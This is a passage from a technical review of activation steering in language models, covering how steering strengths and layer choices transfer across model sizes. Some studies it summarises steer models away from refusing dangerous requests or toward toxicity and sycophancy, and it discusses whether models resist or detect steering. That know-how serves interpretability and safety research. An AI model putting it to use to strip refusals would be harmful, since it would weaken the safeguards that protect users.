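Kang and Kim therefore fix the multiplier at 100 and vary the number of layers. For each new token, their method starts by steering every layer. If the unsteered model gives the resulting token less than half the probability of its top choice, the method drops the less influential half of the layers and tries again. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.8%. It reached 80.2% when the method dropped layers in random order and 79.0% when it dropped the most influential ones first. Steering any fixed number of layers did worse than the adaptive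 method, and steering many layers at every token sharply lowered accuracy.

The same multiplier also improved results on other models, by 0.3 percentage points on Llama 3.2 1B and by 3.2, 2.0 and 1.9 points on the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. These gains are weak evidence that an exact value transfers, because the setting works equally well anywhere from 10 to 100,000. The number of layers does affect results, and the method chooses it separately for each token.

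The result doesn't carry over directly to added vectors, whose effect grows gradually over a useful range of strengths. With these, steering more layers mostly means a larger total push. Keeping the fraction of layers fixed turns 4 of 32 into 10 of 80, and if the vectors point the same way, the push at each layer has to fall to 40% of its original size to keep the total constant. The training rules for depth divide each block's output by the number of layers to control the same kind of sum.

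Steering vectors computed as differences of means need an extra correction when several neighbouring layers are edited, because a strength tuned for one layer will be too high. The residual stream is a running sum, so the difference at layer 16 already contains most of the difference at layer 15. Adding both vectors at full strength moves the stream at layer 16 nearly twice as far as adding the layer 16 vector alone.

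### Editing single coordinates

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits individual coordinates of attention or feed-forward activations. Each coordinate's score is the share of answer pairs in which its value is higher for the correct answer than for the matching incorrect one, or the share in which it is lower, whichever is larger. Since the score ignores the size of the activations, coordinates from all layers can be ranked together.

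The method then multiplies the top *k* coordinates by a factor that depends on *α* and the score. If a coordinate is higher for the correct answer in 90% of pairs and *α* is 10, it becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 times as large. On Gemma 2 9B, editing at most 100 feed-forward coordinates raised average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests from 78.2% to 84.0%. Contrastive activation addition, which changes all 3,584 coordinates of the stream, reached 81.1%. The new method reached 79.1% when the coordinates were chosen at random.

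Feng and colleagues swept both settings from 1 to 100 on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best values varied widely despite the models' similar sizes. The best counts for the three models were 2, 64 and 100 on Winogrande, and 100, 8 and 100 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Any effect of model size would have to be distinguished from this variation.

Their 21 best settings also show a trade-off between count and strength. In the four cases where the best count was 100, the best *α* was between 10 and 20. In the three cases where it was 2 or 4, the best *α* was 50 or 100. The counts differ by a factor of 25 to 50, and the strengths by a factor of 2.5 to 10. That is closer to the factor of 5 to 7 expected for unrelated edits than to the 25 to 50 expected for aligned ones. However, the sweep only tested *α* up to 100, so it could not have found the much higher strengths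 that aligned edits would need. The cases also mix different tasks and models.

The method still helped on two much larger models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before and after | Llama 3.3 70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.8%; 88.7% | 89.5%; 90.7% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 93.4%; 97.8% | 98.6%; 99.2% |
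| Winogrande | 66.0%; 67.2% | 78.1%; 80.0% |

Steering the 70B model on COPA produced three more correct answers out of 500 questions. Feng and colleagues report these accuracies without saying how many units they edited or how strongly, so the results show that fine-grained steering can work at 70B but not how its settings changed with model size.

### When the parts themselves differ

The number of edited parts is a less useful measure when the parts differ in size between models. Heads have 128 coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 256 in Gemma 2 9B, so editing 48 heads changes 6,144 coordinates in the first and 12,288 in the second. Editing the same number of coordinates in each model would make the edits equal in extent, though their effects could still differ.

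Many newer models also share keys and values between heads. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, each serving eight heads. Multiplying one stored key, as Kang and Kim do, therefore affects eight heads at once. ITI acts later, on each head's separate output, so the number of heads it edits is still a count of individual heads. But heads that share values may have similar truthful directions. Whether their edits also point in similar directions in the residual stream depends on how each head's part of the output matrix transforms them.

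In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of a layer's feed-forward networks, or experts. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, uses 8 for each token and uses each expert equally often. If someone edits 96 neurons scattered unevenly over the experts, an average of only six edits are active for each token, and the number varies from token to token. The strength that suits six active edits could be far too high for a token whose experts contain 20. Editing attention heads or the stream avoids this problem, although a changed stream can still send a token to different experts.

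### An experiment that would separate count from size

None of these studies reports the best count and strength for more than one model size in the same family. Ji kept the count constant across model sizes, while Todd and colleagues kept the share constant. Because they used different methods for different purposes, comparing their results can't show which choice was right.

The Qwen3 family would suit a direct test because width and the number of heads do not grow in proportion across its published configurations. All five models below have heads with 128 coordinates and 8 sets of keys and values per layer.

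| Qwen3 model | Width | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,024 | 448 |
| 1.7B | 2,048 | 448 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 1,152 |
| 8B | 4,096 | 1,152 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 1,600 |

An experimenter would rank the heads of each model with the same data, then edit the top 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 at five strengths each. That takes 25 runs per model for one behaviour, or 125 across five models. In every run, the experimenter should also measure how far the residual stream moved at a fixed relative depth. If only the total movement matters, the scores for all five head counts will fall on one curve when plotted against that distance.

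Between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, the width doubles and the number of heads stays the same, so a change in the best strength can't come from the number of heads. Between 1.7B and 4B, the number of heads rises 2.6-fold while the width grows by only a quarter. If editing 48 heads worked best in the 1.7B model, the best number in the 4B model would be 48 under a fixed-count rule and about 123 under a fixed-share rule. A further set of runs should edit 48 heads drawn at random from the top 192. Comparing these runs with runs that edit all 192 would test the effect of the number of heads while keeping their average quality the same, which Li and colleagues' test on all heads could not do.

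Until someone runs such a test, a search for ITI settings on a 70B model has to allow for both rules by trying 48 to 240 heads and strengths from about 3 to 15.

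## Do larger models respond less to steering?

A setting taken from a small model can also fail because the larger model responds less to the same steering strength. If the response changed predictably with model size, users could adjust the strength to compensate. But of three studies, one found that larger models respond less, one found that they respond more, and one found no clear change.

### Three trends in three directions

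*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* reports the decline. The experimenters steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models towards and away from refusing dangerous requests, and recorded how much this changed their choice of the refusing answer. They took the largest change at any layer as a model's response, *y*, and fitted it to the number of parameters in billions, *x*:

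*y* = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42*x*)

On the curve, the response is 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. About 92% of the decline therefore occurs between 7B and 13B, and the fivefold increase in size from 13B to 70B lowers the response by only 0.01.

The exponential shape has little support. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through any three points that fall and then level off, which leaves no measurement to test it. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, outside the range of the data, the curve also predicts an impossible change in probability of more than 1.

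The paper suggests that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the steered layer. The decline doesn't fit this explanation well. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, which leaves roughly 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. If those later layers drowned out the vector, most of the decline should come between 13B and 70B, where their number doubles.

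Billa instead found that the response to steering grew with model size in five sizes of Pythia, a model family trained on the same text at every size. The test used 23 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. For each pair, Billa added the difference of means to prompts with one answer and measured how much the probability of the other answer rose.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
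|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Concepts classed as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The average effect grew about 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest. But the 410M model did as well as the 6.9B model, so the evidence for growth comes almost entirely from the weak result at 160M. The number of steerable concepts rose more steadily and levelled off at 2.8B, but Billa counted them without steering the models. He classed a concept as steerable if applying the output matrix to some intermediate layer gave the right answer for more than 10% of prompts.

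Larger models may respond more because they know more. Steering can't make a model choose between Europe and Asia if the model doesn't distinguish them. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that steered models towards calling a particular software tool. Steering worked in 81% to 100% of cases on instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, and in 27% to 92% on the four smaller ones. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, chose tools at the chance rate of one in fifteen even without steering.

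Wu and colleagues audited 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, but looked for a size trend only in the five Qwen3 models up to 14B. They first used a common method that steers with an unscaled difference of means, applies the same coefficient at the same relative depth in every model, and scores the result by the probability of the target word's first token. The measured effect grew steadily with model size, which made it look like an ability that emerges in larger models.

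The significant trend disappeared when they corrected any one of three choices:

- *Units.* Use relative strength.
- *Operating point.* Tune the layer and strength for each model on separate concepts.
- *Readout.* Score the target words against control words, as in the Paris and Tokyo test.

With all three corrections and 24 concepts, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, from the smallest model to the largest. The fitted slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6B and 14B, so the total fitted rise is 1.4, on an average effect of 12.

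With a different fixed setting, steering appeared to become less effective as the same five models increased in size. At the hand-picked depth of 0.67, the share of concepts that passed the tests for a specific effect was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. A researcher could therefore have reported either improvement or decline with size, depending on the setting.

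### How certain is the flat trend?

Wu and colleagues describe their result as a failure to detect a trend rather than evidence that there is none. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also note that the Qwen3 models of different sizes come from separate training runs.

Their interval probably understates the uncertainty. They calculated it by resampling the concepts, which treats the five models as fixed. Predicting a sixth model also requires accounting for the scatter between models, which is large. An ordinary regression on the five averages gives nearly the same slope, 0.30, but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3.

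A second analysis by Wu and colleagues gave a similarly wide interval for the same slope, from −2.87 to +4.05, which is compatible with a flat trend, a substantial rise or a substantial fall. They attribute the extra width to using three test prompts per concept instead of six. But halving the number of prompts should make an interval at most about 1.4 times as wide, and this one is eight times as wide as the six-prompt interval.

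The second analysis also qualifies the claim that the apparent growth was an artefact. With the improved readout, but still using raw units and a fixed layer, the slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62). The trend was no longer significant, but the estimate was not much smaller than the +0.31 from the fully corrected analysis. The corrections weakened the evidence for growth but did not show that growth was absent.

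### Why the studies disagree

The three studies measured different things.

| | *Scaling laws for activation steering* | Billa | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 2 chat, 7B to 70B | Pythia, 0.16B to 6.9B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B |
| Target | refusal | 23 pairs of answers | 24 concepts |
| Strength | one contrast | one contrast | best fraction of the stream for each model |
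| Score | choice of the refusing answer | probability of one word | log-probability of target words relative to control words |
| Trend | falls | rises | none detected |

One cause is that a change in probability depends on the starting probability. A push that adds 2 to the log-odds of an answer multiplies its odds by about 7.4.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | +5.9 points |
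| 10% | 45.1% | +35.1 points |
| 90% | 98.5% | +8.5 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 points |

If a larger Pythia model raises the starting probability of the target word from 1% to 10%, the same push will look six times as effective. If a larger Llama 2 model is already closer to always refusing, the same push towards refusal will look weaker. The starting probability can also explain why steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it in all three Llama 2 models. From 90%, a push of −2 lowers the probability by 35 points, four times as much as a push of +2 raises it. The Llama 2 paper offers a similar explanation, that safety training had left more room to reduce refusal than to increase it.

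The way steering strength was measured may also explain the weaker response in larger models. The Llama 2 and Pythia experiments both used steering vectors about as long as the natural contrast, without adjusting for the length of the residual stream. In Qwen3, the ratio of the contrast's length to the stream's length varied by a factor of 2.25. If it varied as much in Llama 2, and the response was proportional to relative strength, this alone could produce the fitted drop from 0.21 to 0.09. The Llama 2 paper leaves stronger vectors to future work, so its results can't show whether the larger models needed a longer vector or would have responded weakly to a vector of any length.

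The studies also differ in whether they tuned the steering strength. The Llama 2 and Pythia results show the response at a fixed strength, while Wu and colleagues measured the best response they could get from each model. Both findings can be true of the same model family if larger models need stronger steering to reach the same peak response. The response at a fixed strength would then fall with size, while the best response would stay level.

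*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest reliability test so far, shows how much tuning can matter. It tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method was Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which stand in for worked examples in the prompt. With the usual strength and number of attention heads, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over both settings raised that to 52%. Without such a search, many of these models would have looked hard to steer.

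Even with the search, 24% of combinations recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy. The second method, task vectors, overwrites a layer's activation instead of adding to it. It reached the 90% level in only 35% of combinations, but worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. The third, DoLa, adjusts the model's predictions by comparing its last layer with an earlier one. Of ten models tested on TruthfulQA, it clearly helped only two, the original Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B. So the only visible effect of size was that task vectors worked more reliably in larger models.

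A newer comparison found the reverse for steering vectors. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered OLMo 2 7B and 32B towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. The 7B model gave consistently better results across four ways of computing the vector. But their main experiments steered every layer with a raw multiplier, and the 32B model has 64 layers while the 7B model has 32. The vector is therefore added twice as many times in the larger model, which could damage its text at a lower multiplier.

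### Families differ more than sizes

Among the larger models in Wu and colleagues' audit, a difference between model families could easily look like an effect of size. The table gives each model's steering effect at the layer and strength tuned for that model.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |
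| Qwen3 | 14B: 13.1 | 32B: 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | not tested | 72B: 7.1 |

Gemma 2 27B responded three to five times as strongly as the other four large models. Although those four differ in size by a factor of three, their effects range only from 4.5 to 7.1, and the largest had the strongest effect. Among the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the effect also varied by family, from 7.0 for Mistral's to 21.0 for Gemma's. Comparing an 8B Mistral model with a 27B Gemma model would therefore suggest that steering gets much easier with size, while comparing a 9B Gemma model with a 70B Llama model would suggest the opposite.

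In three of the four families with two sizes in the table, the larger model responded less, and in Llama and Qwen3 the effect fell by about 60%. This may not support the Llama 2 result, because Wu and colleagues tested fewer settings on the large models. They tried two layers and three strengths on models from 24B upwards, compared with three layers and five strengths on smaller ones, so they were more likely to miss the best setting for the large models. They therefore conclude only that steering still works at these sizes. The lower numerical precision of the large models seems to have mattered little, since Qwen3 32B gave effects of 4.9 and 4.3 at two levels of precision.

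The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemma 2 27B had by far the largest average effect, but only 54% of its concepts passed the tests for a specific effect. The 24B Mistral model's average effect was a quarter as large, but 92% of its concepts passed.

A different kind of test gave similar results. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) steered models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. Averaged over six steering strengths, the steering succeeded in 24.2% of trials on Qwen2.5 7B and 21.2% on Qwen2.5 32B. Success varied more among four models from different families with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ranging from 14.1% to 33.0%.

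Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, width, vocabulary, attention type and context length, but found no pattern that explained which models responded poorly. They suspect that training data and training stages contribute, but they could not test this because the models' developers had changed many things at once.

### Do capable models resist steering?

Larger models might also respond less to steering if being more capable helps them notice that something is wrong and recover. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but weak enough that its text stays coherent. As models get better at understanding their own output, they might recover from stronger steering, until no usable strength remains.

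The post tests this on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. Its author asked "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the answer is a falcon) and steered the models towards "owl", using the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author tried two more questions on only the three smaller models, and the usable range also shrank as size increased.

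Some commenters on the post said the method was too simple and recommended steering more layers. Another reported no clear loss of effect across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, using a method that works on the model's weights. Another attributed the resistance to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. The author agreed that false facts may be unusually hard to steer towards, and suspected that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. The test is therefore weak evidence about traits such as honesty or refusal. A vector from one sentence pair also contains much that is unrelated to owls, and it can ruin the text even if the model does nothing to counteract the steering.

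The best evidence of recovery comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. The experimenters asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate probabilities, while steering them towards an unrelated topic such as body positions. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a remark such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer while the steering continued. It did this in 3.8% of its responses, compared with under 1% for the four smaller models. Differences in units can't explain this result, because the experimenters adjusted the strength of every feature until a model's first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

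Much of this behaviour is a response to the off-topic text the model has already written. When the experimenters gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the start of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In the matching steered runs, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. So the model didn't need to detect the steering vector to restart, and steering made recovery harder.

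Reading on-topic text explains only part of the effect. In another test, steered text scored 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Prompts can also change how much a model resists steering: an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the share of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%.

The paper states that it can't separate scale from architecture and training. Another possible cause is the number of layers after the steered one. The experimenters steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 of 32, which left 13. In any case, successful corrections occurred in only 3.8% of responses, which is too few to explain a large fall in the average effect of steering.

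A model that can detect steering also doesn't necessarily resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when someone had injected a concept, and the best detected 95.5% of injections. All five models that they tested for resistance became easier to steer towards wrong answers after the training, with success rates rising by 4 to 25 percentage points. The training itself may have weakened the models, but the results gave no sign that detecting steering protects against it.

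Larger models may instead respond less only to the part of a steering vector that doesn't produce the intended effect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether steering along a learned direction or an unrelated one would flip yes-or-no answers. The learned direction worked about as well on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as on smaller models, while the unrelated one disturbed the larger models less. If this holds more generally, the usable range of steering strengths could widen with model size, because the damage would fall while the intended effect remained.

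The most striking failure of steering on a large model comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). Steering along a linear probe's direction had about one-fifteenth of the effect in Qwen3.5 122B that it had in Gemma 3 27B, and steering more strongly did not restore it. The probe still read preferences slightly better in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.946 compared with 0.874 in Gemma. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, and the paper cites earlier evidence that steering along a single direction works less well on such models. Because this was one pilot on one model, the effects of size and architecture can't be separated.

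### Why the response matters for a transferred strength

An equal relative strength doesn't guarantee an equal effect. Suppose the effect on the log-odds of a behaviour is

effect = *g* · *s*

where *s* is the relative strength and *g* is the gain, the response per unit of relative strength. A small model has a gain of 8 and needs an effect of 2, so *s* must be at least 0.25. If its text breaks down above 0.5, the middle of the usable range is 0.375. The table shows what happens when someone uses 0.375 on a larger model.

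| Larger model | Gain | Breakdown | Usable range | Result at 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same response | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | works |
| Weaker response | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | too weak |
| Weaker response, less damage | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | too weak |
| Weaker response, more damage | 5 | 0.35 | none | too weak, and already incoherent |

In the third case, multiplying the strength by 8/5 gives 0.6, the middle of the new range. A conversion rule can therefore still work when the gain changes, if the breakdown point moves by the same factor. In the second case, the same multiplication gives too high a strength, and in the fourth, no conversion can help. Such differences are realistic, since *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the usable range varied so much between models that the experimenters compared effect sizes only within a model.

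A weaker best response is less of a problem. If a larger model has a lower peak at the same relative strength, searching again would not improve on the borrowed setting. Wu and colleagues' slope describes how the height of the peak changes with model size, so even a precisely flat slope would not show that one relative strength suits every size. Their other measurements suggest that it doesn't, because the peak fell at different relative strengths in different models. They tested strengths in steps that mostly doubled.

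An experimenter could measure the gain directly with only a few weak pushes on each model, scoring them by the change in log-odds so that the starting probability matters less. If the gain changed smoothly along a model ladder, the experimenter could extrapolate it to the next size, ideally using more sizes than the fitted curve has constants. They would still have to measure the breakdown point separately.

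## Have settings or vectors found on a small model worked on a larger one?

The best evidence that a setting can transfer from a small model to a larger one comes from merging fine-tuned models and fitting small adapters, two methods related to steering. In work on steering itself, researchers have more often transferred the vector and have usually chosen the strength and layer separately for each model. A vector is the direction of steering, and the settings determine where and how strongly it is applied, so transferring one successfully is little evidence that the other will transfer.

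### Merging coefficients

Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of a model by doing arithmetic on their weights. Let *θ*₀ be the weights of the original model and *θ*ᵢ its weights after fine-tuning on task *i*. The difference between them, *τ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀, is the task vector. The merged model has the weights

*θ*₀ + *α*₁*τ*₁ + *α*₂*τ*₂ + …

The coefficients *α* play a similar role to steering strength. The merged model barely learns the tasks if they are too small, and the tasks interfere with one another if they are too large. Testing one set of coefficients means building and evaluating a whole merged model, which is slow for large models. In *α Transfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for coefficients on a small model and reused them on a larger one from the same family. They transferred only the coefficients, and the larger model's task vectors came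 from fine-tuning that model on the same tasks.

To see whether the same coefficients suit both models, the researchers merged each model with many combinations of coefficients and compared the accuracies using rank correlation, where 1 means the combinations ranked in the same order at both sizes. They then measured how much accuracy the larger model lost when it used the small model's best coefficients instead of its own. They used eight tasks and six merging methods for the image models (CLIP and SigLIP), and four tasks and three methods for the Qwen3 language models.

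| Small model → larger model | Parameters | Rank correlation | Accuracy lost, in points | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 → ViT-L/14 | 88M → 304M | 0.58 | 0.4 to 7.0 | 3.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 → ViT-L/14 | 86M → 304M | 0.84 | 3.0 to 5.6 | 3.7 |
| SigLIP Base → Large | 93M → 316M | 0.79 | 0.1 to 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 1.7B | 0.6B → 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.1 to 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 4B | 0.6B → 4B | 0.90 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.3 |

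For the Qwen3 models, searching on the small model was 11 to 20 times faster than on the target, and for the 4B target it cut peak memory from 40 GB to 6 GB. Two of the three methods lost no accuracy on the 4B model, as we would expect if the searches on both sizes picked the same point on the grid.

But a high rank correlation did not guarantee a small loss. With the simplest merging method, which uses one coefficient for all tasks, the CLIP pair with a correlation of 0.58 lost 0.43 points, while the pair with 0.84 lost 3.09. This can happen because the correlation covers the whole range of coefficients, most of which would not be used in practice, while the loss depends only on whether the two models' accuracy peaks at the same coefficient and how steeply the larger model's accuracy falls away from its peak.

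The fair baseline is also higher than zero, because anyone can average the fine-tuned models with equal weights without a search. In 3 of the 18 image-model cases, the borrowed coefficients did no better than equal averaging. These include the case with the 3.09-point loss, where both methods scored 72.89%.

Some merging methods give every layer its own coefficient, which raises the same problem as choosing a steering layer. Huang and colleagues matched layers by relative depth. If the small model has *B*_s blocks and the large one *B*_l, block *b* of the large model takes its coefficient from block

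*b* · *B*_s / *B*_l, rounded up

of the small one. Going from 12 blocks to 24, block 13 takes the coefficient of block 7. Compared with optimizing the coefficients directly on the larger model, this was 1.5 to 2.7 points worse for the CLIP pair with the lowest correlation and 0.35 to 0.68 points better for the other two image pairs. Interpolating between neighbouring blocks gave almost the same results as copying.

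A setting taken from the smaller model can beat one found by searching directly on the larger model here because the larger model used so much memory that its batches held 4 examples instead of 16. The methods also optimize the model's confidence on unlabelled data, not its accuracy, so the setting they find may not be the most accurate one. The results show that matching layers by relative depth can work, but both versions of the mapping use relative depth, so their agreement doesn't show that another mapping would do worse.

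### Why these coefficients may transfer more easily than steering strengths

A coefficient of 1 has the same meaning in every model because, with a single task, *θ*₀ + 1 · *τ* is exactly the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning determines how far the weights should move, and the coefficient is the fraction of that distance to use. If fine-tuning moves the weights of a small model by a length of 3 and those of a large model by 10, a coefficient of 0.4 moves them by 1.2 and 4. The coefficient needs no conversion between models because each task vector already includes its own scale.

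The closest equivalent in steering is to compute a new difference of means on the larger model and reuse the multiplier. This also adjusts for changes of scale, but no training ensures that the later layers produce the intended behaviour at a multiplier of 1. A task vector changes all the layers together, in proportions that worked in fine-tuning. With one task, a coefficient of 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the fine-tuned model, so every value in between lies between two working models. Steering has no comparable endpoint that is known to be safe.

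Huang and colleagues explain the transfer differently. They suggest that the best coefficients reflect how strongly the tasks compete, which depends more on the tasks and the model family than on size. Steering towards a single behaviour involves no competing tasks. Damage to the model's text limits how strongly it can be applied, and there is less reason to expect that limit to stay the same as models grow.

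The merging experiments were also tightly controlled, since the team fine-tuned every model itself. Longer fine-tuning would normally produce a longer task vector, so the same coefficient would move the weights further. The team leaves transfer between different fine-tuning recipes to future work.

### One set of relative strengths for several model sizes

The second test is closer to steering because its setting controls a change to the residual stream. *LoCA* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits adapters, small matrices attached to a frozen model, without running backpropagation at every training step. For each layer, it estimates a correction to the stream that should reduce the model's prediction error, then solves for the adapter that comes closest to producing that correction. It repeats the whole process up to 40 times.

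A setting, *η*, controls the size of the correction. At first it was an absolute number, and a value that worked on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed completely at 14 billion, where the method fell back on the unmodified model. Xia and colleagues then made *η* relative:

correction = *η* · (size of the stream / size of the raw correction) · raw correction

An *η* of 0.01 now changes the stream by 1% of its typical size in any model. They tried 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 on every model and kept whichever gave the lowest loss on held-out data. LoRA is a standard way of training adapters with backpropagation. The table shows how much of LoRA's improvement each version recovered, where 1 means it matched LoRA.

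| Model | Task | Absolute *η* | Best of three relative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.94, tuned by hand | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | SST-2 | 0.91, tuned by hand | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SST-2 | 0.89, tuned by hand | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SST-2 | 0.82, tuned by hand | 0.94 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | SST-2 | about 0, reused | 0.93 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | BoolQ | 0.06, reused | 1.02 |
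| SmolLM2 1.7B | ARC-Easy | 0.07, reused | 1.29 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.02, reused | 0.93 |

The SmolLM2 rows are the strongest evidence for relative units. On this second model family, reusing the old absolute value recovered at most 7% of LoRA's improvement, while the relative set recovered at least 93% on all four tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

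Only a search range transferred, though, not a single value. Each model still needed its own test of three candidates, and the results don't show how any one candidate would have performed across all the models. The candidates are also too far apart to test the width rules. Qwen2.5 7B is four times as wide as the 0.5B model, so the fixed-length rule predicts that the best relative strength would halve. Neighbouring candidates differ by a factor of at least three, so the same one could easily be best at both sizes under either rule.

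*η* also works more like a learning rate than a steering strength. The method recomputes its corrections after every round, so later rounds can partly undo a step that went too far, and it keeps the unmodified model if nothing helps. Each correction is at most 3% of the stream, whereas Lim and colleagues used single pushes of 50% to 65% on most of their models.

### A shared limit on relative strength in three reasoning models

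*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a relative limit to actual steering. It used the limit to steer three reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, toward safe responses to harmful requests. The method adds a vector to the residual stream only once, at the third token of the chain of thought. All three models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, but the two smaller ones are Qwen models and the largest is a Llama model.

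The team did not expect one raw strength to suit all three models. They fixed the strength for the Llama model in advance. For each Qwen model, they searched a grid of strengths and kept those that met these conditions:

- the push was at most 0.55 of the average length of the stream;
- unsafe continuations became less likely;
- the model's loss on safe continuations rose by no more than 2.5%.

From the remaining strengths, the researchers chose the one that best separated safe continuations from unsafe ones. The two Qwen models therefore had the same upper limit on relative strength, chosen to match the scale seen in the Llama model, but their actual relative strengths could differ.

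| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 17 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 20 of 32 |
| Raw strength | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Fully safe responses, before and after | 9.9%; 27.7% | 20.2%; 58.9% | 30.2%; 79.9% |
| Gain, in points | 17.8 | 38.7 | 49.7 |
| Extra refusals of harmless requests, in points | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The side effects were nearly the same in all three models, while the benefit differed almost threefold. The side effects were similar partly because the procedure directly limited the damage to safe text in the Qwen models, but it did nothing to equalize the benefit. We would expect this result if the benefit and the side effects follow different rules. It means that a strength chosen to be equally harmless in two models may not be equally useful in both.

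Zhang and colleagues searched for the strength again on both Qwen models and learned a new direction for each, so they carried neither over from another model. They chose the layers in advance, at a relative depth of 0.61 to 0.63, without searching for the best one. The raw strengths of 8 and 12 multiply separately learned vectors, so their ratio of 1.5 doesn't give the ratio between the sizes of the pushes. It therefore doesn't support √*d* scaling, although it is close to 1.53, the square root of the ratio between the Qwen models' widths.

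Further tests on the Llama model suggest that a setting taken from another model would often have worked there. Halving or doubling the strength left the share of safe responses between 76.6% and 79.7%. Moving the edit to any of four other layers, ranging from layer 9 to layer 32, also made little difference when the team learned a new direction for that layer.

The likely reason is that the push works mainly by changing one word. In 94% of the cases checked, it changed the next word from "I" to "the", which led the model towards refusing. When the team swapped in that word and left the activations alone, they got about 98% of the gain. Once a push is strong enough to change the word, more strength adds little, so a wide range of strengths works. The range is narrower for methods that push at every token, because the damage can build up as the text grows.

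### Mapping a vector from one model to another

Nobody can add a small model's steering vector directly to a wider model, because it has too few coordinates. A learned map can translate it. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models of one family, trained on similar data, represent text in ways that differ by little more than a linear transformation. If so, a map fitted on ordinary text should also work for steering vectors:

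1. Run the same texts through both models and record the activations at one layer of each, preferably at a similar relative depth.
2. Find the matrix *A* and the fixed vector *p* for which *Ah* + *p*, computed from the small model's activation *h*, comes closest to the large model's activation.
3. Compute a steering vector on the small model and multiply it by *A*.

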